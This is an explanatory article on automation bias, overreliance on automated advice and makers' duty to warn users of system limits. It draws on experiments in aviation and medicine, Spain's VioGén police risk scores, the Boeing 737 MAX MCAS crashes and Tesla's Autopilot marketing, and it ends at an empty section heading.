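# Overreliance on automated safety recommendations and the duty to warn users of system limitations

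## What are automation bias, overreliance and the duty to warn?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other information, including information that contradicts it. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying how pilots use cockpit computers, and the concern has since spread to medicine, driving, shipping, policing and the military. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or letting the system make a decision it is not fit to make. The duty to warn is a product maker's legal obligation to tell users about certain risks, including the risk that they will rely on the product where it fails.

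Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the sepsis protocol called for immediate intravenous fluids. Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough to handle a rapid infusion, and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. (The Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports instead that the patient received a slow infusion.) The hospital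 declined to comment on the case.

### Errors of commission and omission

If Hart had started the infusion, he would have made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from a machine. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, describes this as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. The sepsis flag may have been correct, since neither news account establishes whether the woman had sepsis. The harmful part of the advice was the treatment the hospital had attached to the flag.

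An omission error is a failure to act on a danger because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants overlooked more prescribing mistakes when the alert software missed them than when there was no alert software. Omission errors are harder for the operator to catch because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

People also make the opposite error, underreliance, which means rejecting a system's output when it is right. If the woman had been septic with healthy kidneys, Hart's refusal would have delayed a treatment she needed. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires some ability to tell the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that a user who accepts everything a highly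 accurate system recommends will score well but is merely complying.

Automation bias is a tendency in how a person weighs evidence. Overreliance is related, but it happens in a particular case, and an observer can often identify it only afterwards. An operator who cannot check a usually reliable system may accept wrong advice without being biased. Better instructions or a second source of information might help that operator, but urging them to be more careful would not.

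### Where the ideas come from

Concern about overreliance predates the term "automation bias". Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants and aircraft in which engineers had automated routine control and left a person to watch for trouble. Vigilance studies had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. Engineers also install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Manual skills also fade without use, so the person who takes over in an emergency may be out of practice just when the process needs unusual handling.

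Bainbridge wrote about the design of the job, while Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people in such jobs make decisions. Their work in the 1990s, including a 1996 book chapter, established the term automation bias. *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in simulated flights by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, attributes the errors to people treating the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for actively seeking and weighing information. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. An operator who follows a good aid saves effort and is usually right, but the same habit leads to an error when the aid fails.

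In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, their term for overreliance, from disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that an alarm catches 9 of them but also goes off for 99 of the other 990. Of its 108 alarms, eleven in twelve will be false, and staff who learn this may start to ignore the true ones too. Parasuraman and Riley added a further category, abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on the people who remain responsible. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may originate in design or management decisions made well before the operator saw any advice.

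In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See argue that trust explains much of why some people rely on a system that others ignore, but they distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, and it can differ from trust because of time pressure, workload or the effort of using the system. An employer's rules can also make people rely on a system they don't trust. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis in California, who drew blood from a patient after a sepsis alert that she did not believe. Overriding the alert required a physician's approval, and Beebe said she could face discipline if she was wrong. The test came back negative. UC Davis said that it recommends such protocols but does not require them,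 and that nurses do not face discipline for an override unless it blatantly violates standards of care. Because Beebe followed the alert without trusting it, lowering her trust further would not have changed what she did.

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust can also be too coarse, as when a nurse trusts an alert equally for every kind of patient even though it works much better for some than for others. In discussions of AI models, calibration more often means how closely a system's confidence, as conveyed by its wording or a displayed figure, matches how often it is right. The following sections use this second meaning.

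Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that automation bias overlaps with complacency, the poor monitoring of a system that seems to be running well, and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Automation bias and complacency affect experts as well as novices, which suggests that overreliance is not just a beginner's mistake.

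### The maker, the deployer and the operator

Three parties were involved in the advice that reached Hart. The maker is the company that develops or sells the system (the "provider" in EU law). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the hospital. The operator is the person who receives the advice and decides what to do.

Each of them holds information that the others lack. The maker is best placed to know which data went into the system, how often it failed in testing, and its operating limits, meaning the conditions it was designed and tested for. The maker usually shares this knowledge through the instructions for use, which tell deployers and operators what the system is for, how well it works and where it fails. A hospital knows its own patients and staffing, and decides what must happen after an alert. The nurse can observe the patient directly. Ziad Obermeyer,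 a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. In Hart's case, the decisive fact was a catheter under the patient's collarbone.

Information often fails to pass between them. Before UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, nurses wanted to know how it would perform on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. The first question was mainly for the maker, because only testing could answer it, and the second was for the hospital. Beebe says hospital leaders had few clear answers to either. Nurses heard that the device could help detect haemorrhagic strokes early, but Beebe objected that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty rousing the patient, none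 of which the sensor measures. UC Davis dropped the device after a pilot, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

The deployer may also receive overly favourable information. Many US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from the records company Epic. Later evaluations found the model substantially less accurate than its marketing had suggested. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes, and that it has since released an improved version. Nurses on a shift cannot test such a model themselves, though their hospital can test it on its own records.

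*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise looks for causes in users, technical design and organisations. These categories are harder to separate outside large institutions. A private motorist using a driver-assistance system, or someone at home asking a chatbot about a rash, has no deployer between them and the maker, so whatever the maker knows has to reach them directly.

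The duty to warn requires a product's maker to tell users about foreseeable risks that reasonable instructions or warnings could reduce. A maker that fails to do so may have to pay for the resulting harm, though the legal tests vary between jurisdictions. People who are told about a risk may not act differently, so the value of a warning depends partly on how it changes their reliance on the product.

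### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is how often an operator accepts advice, counted separately for right and wrong advice. In an invented example, a system is right in 85 of 100 cases, and an operator accepts 95% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. After the maker adds a warning, these rates fall to 88% and 30%. The example assumes that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer and rejecting right advice always to a wrong one, as happens when there are only two options.

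| Average result per 100 cases | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80.75 | 74.8 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 4.25 | 10.2 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 9 | 4.5 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 | 10.5 |
| **Cases the operator gets right** | **86.75** | **85.3** |

Overreliance has halved, and yet the operator gets slightly fewer cases right. The operator has not become worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between the two acceptance rates has in fact grown, from 35 percentage points to 58. Accuracy falls because right advice is so much more common than wrong advice. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* the rate at which the operator accepts right advice and *w* the rate for wrong advice, the share of cases the operator gets right is

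*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

With *p* at 0.85, a one-point drop in *a* cancels out a 5.7-point gain in *w*. The warning raised *w* by only about 4.3 points for each point it took off *a*, so accuracy fell. With a weaker system, right in 80 of 100 cases, the same change in behaviour would have raised accuracy slightly, from 84% to 84.4%. A warning that improves accuracy with a mediocre system can therefore lower it with a better one.

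Accuracy counts all errors equally, but in practice they are rarely equally harmful. The warning in the example prevents 4.5 cases of overreliance and adds 5.95 of underreliance, so it is worth having if following wrong advice does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That is clearly the case if wrong advice leads to an irreversible treatment and rejecting right advice leads only to another test. But if rejecting a correct alert leaves sepsis untreated for hours, the same warning may lead to deaths. The fall in overreliance is not enough to tell which situation applies.

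Acceptance rates also don't measure whether the advice caused the error, since an operator who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. Some experiments ask for an answer before showing the advice, and count overreliance only when a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method and notes that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer already matches the advice. In the example, suppose the operator would have been wrong without help in 3 of the 15 cases with wrong advice, and accepted the advice in all 3. Only 6 of the 9 acceptances would then count as overreliance, out of the 12 cases in which the operator was right at first, so the rate would be 50% instead of 60%.

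Asking people for a first answer makes them think before they see the advice, and a sepsis flag may appear before the nurse has examined anyone. A comparison group without the system avoids both problems. Skitka used one in a simulated flying task, where students with a monitoring aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 and the others 0.18. Reporting only the total would have shown an improvement and hidden these omission errors.

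All of these methods need a distinct piece of advice and a known right answer. Conversations with language models, the systems behind chatbots, often have neither. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a user may accept one claim in a reply and reject another, and that a model's influence can build up over many exchanges. When there is no known right answer, they propose looking at outcomes, so that overreliance would mean relying on the model and not achieving the desired result. This definition can be applied to career or relationship advice, but it also makes the measure depend partly on luck. A person who follows sound medical advice and recovers badly would count as having overrelied. The measure would also miss people who follow poor advice and recover anyway.

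## How often do people follow wrong automated advice?

Most figures come from experiments in which researchers plant errors in a machine's advice and count how many people follow them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, did this with the simulated flying task mentioned in the previous section. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

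Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong prompt for another six. Skitka reported to NASA that the students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

The evidence is stronger for the omission errors described earlier, because both groups faced the same six unannounced events and the students with the aid missed far more of them. The wrong prompts had no such comparison, because students without the aid received no prompts. Some of the 65% may be mistakes the students would have made without the aid, though probably not many, since the unaided students responded correctly to most events.

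On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these results. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, which fits the idea that people use such a system to save effort.

Professional pilots made a similar mistake in a simulator study described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning display falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

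### Wrong advice in medical experiments

In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

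| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps probably overstate the harm. The radiologists never rated the images without a suggestion, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions raising their accuracy rather than wrong ones lowering it. Some of the 12 images may also have been harder than the rest. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist could also give a wrong rating other than the one suggested.

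In a study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham and published in July 2026, ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The tool missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when working alone and 39% with the tool. *Automation bias in action*, the team's own abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

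On 14 cases where the tool had wrongly marked something as suspicious, the readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. The scores displayed beside the marks may be part of the reason. The tool marked any area that scored 10 or more out of 100, so a mark could carry a low score. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone. Two did so with the tool, which marked three areas but scored none of them above 35. If low scores reassured the readers, then the same reliance on the tool that hurt their accuracy on the cancers improved it on the healthy women.

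In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists reviewed 200 mammography examinations. They followed deliberately incorrect AI advice in about a third of cases, according to the outlet's newsletter, *Women's Imaging Insider*.

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested how people respond to wrong AI advice when the evidence against it is on the same screen (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each looked at ten patient cases and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. They always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI prediction, AI notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

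More accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which implies that their concern tended to be high when it should have been low, or low when it should have been high. The prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed both the patient data and the notes, even when these did not support it. However, the experiment measured concern rather than action, and a nurse on a ward who was wrongly worried about a patient might go and look before doing anything else.

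### Studies that found resistance or smaller effects

Doctors in an intensive-care simulation rejected most of the unsafe advice they received. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians each treat six simulated sepsis patients in a mock ward with a mannequin. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, both before and after seeing recommended doses on a screen. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The researchers then asked whether the physicians would stop the recommended doses if these were about to be given automatically, and the physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones. The abstract gives 92%, but that figure includes physicians who had only asked for a senior opinion.

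The design made rejection easier than it might be on a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. They told the physicians that the system had done well on past records but had never been tested prospectively. Nobody was under time pressure, and a question about stopping a treatment encourages doubt about it.

The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If both rates held for a system that gave unsafe advice one time in 20, physicians would stop between six and seven safe recommendations for every unsafe one they stopped. Some of those refusals could still be reasonable, because the best doses for an individual sepsis patient are unknown.

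Physicians who reject a recommendation may still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured how far each physician's dose shifted after seeing the advice, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (full adoption). The shift did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. So a physician might refuse an extreme dose but still prescribe more than they first intended.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved accuracy overall. The researchers found a 7% rate of automation bias, counting only cases where wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct first assessment. They note that an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties. These figures are not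 comparable with the drops in the mammography experiments, because they leave out anyone who was wrong at first and stayed wrong with the machine's support. The AI estimate also influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it produced diagnoses that the physician could not see. When the assistant was wrong and visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of cases. This figure overstates overreliance, because physicians who could not see the assistant made the same error in 38.8% of cases. The cases were deliberately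 difficult, and the same features may have misled both the physicians and the assistant.

The remaining gap of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (P = .09). The data are compatible with both no effect and about five times the odds of a matching error. With the assistant, the share of consultations in which physicians listed the right diagnosis among up to three rose from 62.3% to 74.6%, but physicians in both groups had to work without reference sources. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant and benefits if it looks useful and safe, but the authors published their data and analysis code, so others can check the result.

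Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. If doctors would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases on their own, they would be wrong in about 25 with wrong advice. This effect is far smaller than the mammography experiments suggest.

### Police risk scores in Spain

Data from real use are scarcer. The best-known case is VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007 to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer interviews the woman and fills in a questionnaire, and a formula converts the answers into a risk level. The level determines her protection, which ranges from occasional follow-up calls to a round-the-clock guard. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater, but they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases,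 according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). The same figure appears in an outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, and in a New York Times investigation that attributes it to officials, reprinted as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). All three may have taken the figure from a single count more than ten years old.

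Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid in January 2022 that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The VioGén software rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state.

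These cases are terrible, but a 95% acceptance rate does not by itself prove overreliance. Suppose that 4% of the scores are wrong. Officers who change 5% of scores could then be correcting every error. If 15% are wrong, officers who change only 5% must leave at least 10% uncorrected, even if every change they make is right. The acceptance rate therefore means little without the error rate, and the Spanish government has neither released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness nor allowed an outside audit of the algorithm. (Eticas had to reverse-engineer it.)

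A wrong score is also hard to define. A low score means another attack is unlikely, so some attacks will follow low scores even if the estimates are sound. The Interior Ministry says 14% of women with a low score and 8% of those with a negligible score reported further harm. At the upper levels, police protection may prevent the predicted attack, which makes a correct score look like a false alarm.

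The New York Times found the scores of 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them (56%) had been rated at the two lowest risk levels, while about 83% of active cases in 2024 were classified as facing little risk. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the scores separate higher from lower risk to some extent. The ministry objects to judging the system by these deaths, because some came more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner.

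An officer needs other information to overrule a score. Hemid was tired during her interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said that nobody interviewed them, and staff at her children's school had also seen signs of trouble. Perhaps the police would have investigated further if they had not had a score to rely on. But police unions describe a shortage of trained officers, some of whom are responsible for more than 100 women, which would limit investigations with or without an algorithm.

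Spain has since changed how the system assigns risk. A protocol introduced in March 2019 added a second calculation of the risk of a lethal attack, which can raise the score automatically. Extreme-risk cases rose afterwards, and high-risk cases almost doubled. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) brought in a further protocol and a new platform, VioGén-2, from 30 June 2025. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model abolishes the lowest risk level. Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) says that the overhaul followed scrutiny of the system's effectiveness, including how rarely police challenged its assessments. A woman whom the old formula would have placed at the lowest level no longer depends on an officer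 to move her up from it.

### Counting reported incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for overreliance across many fields using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They gave 1,339 incidents to three language models with identical instructions, and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three classified it that way. By this count, overreliance incidents increased between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

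One author checked the models' labels, but the method still has weaknesses. Two of the three models came from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent human judges would be. Requiring all three models to agree also excludes any real case that even one of them missed.

The definition was also broad, covering any case in which people relied on an AI system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". Once something has gone wrong, almost any amount of checking can look inadequate. The database also contains only reported incidents and does not record how often people received wrong advice and rejected it. It can therefore show that overreliance contributes to harm in many settings, but not how likely someone is to follow a particular piece of wrong advice.

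### What makes overreliance more or less common

Experience reduces overreliance in most of these studies. The clearest evidence comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false AI findings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the findings. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. More experienced experts also depended less on the AI in the pathology experiment.

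Experience does not fully protect people from following wrong advice, though. The very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment gave a correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and the Nottingham readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Inexperienced people can also compensate by asking for help. In the intensive-care simulation, junior physicians requested a second opinion 70% of the time and senior physicians 28%, and the two groups stopped or escalated unsafe advice at about the same rate.

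Adding a second person may prevent fewer errors than one would expect. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared individuals with two-person crews in the flying task. The crews made as many errors as the individuals, perhaps because each member left some of the checking to the other.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues limited experts' time for half of the images. Under time pressure, the experts did not abandon more correct assessments because of the AI, but they relied more heavily on its estimates and made larger errors. Some other studies have found more reliance under time pressure, and others less. The difficulty of checking the advice may matter more. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier work suggesting that people are more likely to trust a system too much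 when its output is harder to verify.

According to the same review, more accurate systems can produce more automation bias, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. The more accurate system can still lead to fewer wrong decisions, even when people follow a larger share of its errors. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and people follow 40% of its errors, they will follow 4 errors per 100 cases. If a better system is wrong in 2% of cases and people follow 80% of its errors, they will follow only 1.6.

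### Why simulated rates may not carry over to practice

Experiments usually include far more errors than a working system would make, because they need enough to measure. The advice was wrong in 12 of 100 events in the flying task, in 12 of 40 mammograms after the opening run in the Dratsch experiment, in a third of the intensive-care scenarios and in 28 of the 60 Nottingham cases. People who see errors this often may become more suspicious than an operator who sees one a month, so overreliance could be more common in real use than in simulations.

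The mix of cases is also unusual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a test set in which half of the mammograms showed cancer, to study how such a high proportion affects radiologists. In ordinary screening, readers detect cancer in about five or six women in 1,000. Someone who expects cancer in half of the images may search harder, or raise more false alarms, than someone who expects it in one image out of 200. Participants also know that their mistakes won't harm any patients, which could make some of them less careful and others more willing to disagree with the machine.

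In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effect is. Sánchez contrasts these with MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. If AI had led radiologists to overlook many cancers they would otherwise have caught, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

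The trial compared two complete ways of organising screening. It did not measure what radiologists did when the AI was wrong, so it does not contradict the Nottingham result. Radiologists using AI may well miss more of the cancers that the AI misses, but find enough extra cancers with its help to make up for them.

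## How do missing or poor instructions lead operators to overtrust a system?

In several of the experiments above, the researchers told people that the machine could be wrong. Operators outside the laboratory often get less information. They first judge what a system can do from its name, its advertising and perhaps a demonstration, and the system then works the first few dozen times they use it. If the maker has not told them its operating limits, nothing corrects a mistaken idea of what it can do until it fails, and in a car or an aircraft the first failure may be fatal.

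Early successes are weak evidence that a system is reliable when its failures are rare. Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing, a firm that evaluates car technology, says in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system will eventually get something wrong, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. If serious errors happened at random, once every 1,000 miles on average, a new owner who drives 250 miles a week would have a 78% chance of getting through the first week without one and a 37% chance of getting through the first four weeks. By then the owner may have stopped watching closely.

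CSET describes research in which drivers who learned about assistance systems solely by using them began to misuse or misunderstand them after only a few encounters. Drivers with a little experience of a system can be more overconfident than those with none. In at least one study, drivers who first used a more capable system carried the same level of trust over to other systems that might be less capable.

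### Four gaps in the instructions

Makers can leave a false impression uncorrected in four ways. They may not disclose a function at all, so the operator doesn't know it exists. They may disclose the function but not its limits, which worried the UC Davis nurses who asked how a chest sensor would perform on different body types. They may state the limits where hardly anyone reads them, such as deep in a car manual. Or they may change the system in an update without giving new instructions, so that what the operator learned earlier is no longer true.

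A fuller manual can describe functions and limits that were left out, but it does little about limits that nobody reads, and the extra pages may make them harder to find. Updates are a particular problem for experienced operators, who have the most reason to think they already know the system. According to CSET, drivers sometimes receive new functions over the air with only written notes and do not have to pass a test before using them.

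### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing wanted the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, to fly so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. The new model's larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

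In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training, saying it would operate only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. But Boeing had extended MCAS to work at lower speeds and to move the tail further. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training-requirements group about this change. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Boeing also had a commercial motive. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

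Pilots therefore did not know that MCAS existed, that it relied on a single sensor, or that it could start again five seconds after they had corrected it. Some of what they knew was out of date. On the earlier 737, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric motor from moving the tail in the nose-down direction, but MCAS bypassed that cut-off. CSET recommends that makers explain any departure from an established design to people used to the older version, which Boeing did not do.

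On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS soon after Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta. A stall warning was already shaking the control column, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly brought it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

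Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 final report. One was that the manuals and training lacked guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for crews to respond. They also cited MCAS's reliance on one of the plane's two sensors, a repair shop's miscalibration of that sensor, the lack of a working alert for when the sensors disagreed, and poor coordination between the pilots.

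The same aircraft had developed the same fault on a flight the evening before. That crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, had never heard of MCAS either, but they used an existing procedure for a tail that moves by itself. They switched off the tail's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the tail with a hand wheel. Boeing had assumed that any crew would recognise the problem and follow that procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not face the stall warning and conflicting instruments it caused. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

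After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the existing procedure. Boeing did not name MCAS until it sent another message a few days later. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced the same failure and switched off the tail's electric motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. Electric power to the tail then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people aboard. Ethiopian investigators attributed it to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but objected that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's handling of the emergency, including their failure to control the aircraft's speed.

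The Lion Air crash is good evidence that leaving a function out of the manual can make an emergency harder to understand. It is weaker evidence that describing the function there would have saved the flight, since the Ethiopian crew had more information and still lost control. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required more than better instructions. Boeing had to change MCAS so that it compared both sensors and acted only once per event, and pilots had to practise the failure in a simulator.

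The pilots trusted what they had learned about the 737, but Boeing had changed the aircraft without telling them. This is not a typical case of automation bias, because pilots cannot favour the output of a system they have never heard of.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla, by contrast, did tell drivers about the limits of Autopilot. The feature combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a "Level 2" system, meaning that the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla has consistently maintained that its owner's manual and website make this clear, according to Automotive Report's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*. In a filing that accompanies NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road safety regulator, Tesla wrote that Autosteer is for controlled-access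 highways, with the driver's hands on the wheel at all times. (A separate feature covers city streets.)

NHTSA found that Tesla's name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other makers generally used words such as "assist" or "team". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) records that from May 2021 Tesla also advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although no car with the company's driver-assistance features could drive itself without supervision. The DMV ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", Tesla's more advanced package, were misleading.

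Safety statistics can mislead too. In a June 2026 letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object to how Tesla supports its claims that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving. Drawing partly on a Reuters investigation, they write that Tesla compared its airbag crashes with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them milder. Tesla also counts a crash only if the system was active in the five seconds before it, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. The senators warn that such figures can encourage drivers to rely on the system too much, but they do not measure this effect.

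Daily use also undermined the manual's instructions. Autopilot was easy to switch on and handled much of the driving, and NHTSA found that this made drivers more confident. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and Autosteer switched off if they persisted. Other makers' systems paused and then resumed, so drivers could steer a little without losing the assistance. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

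### What NHTSA found

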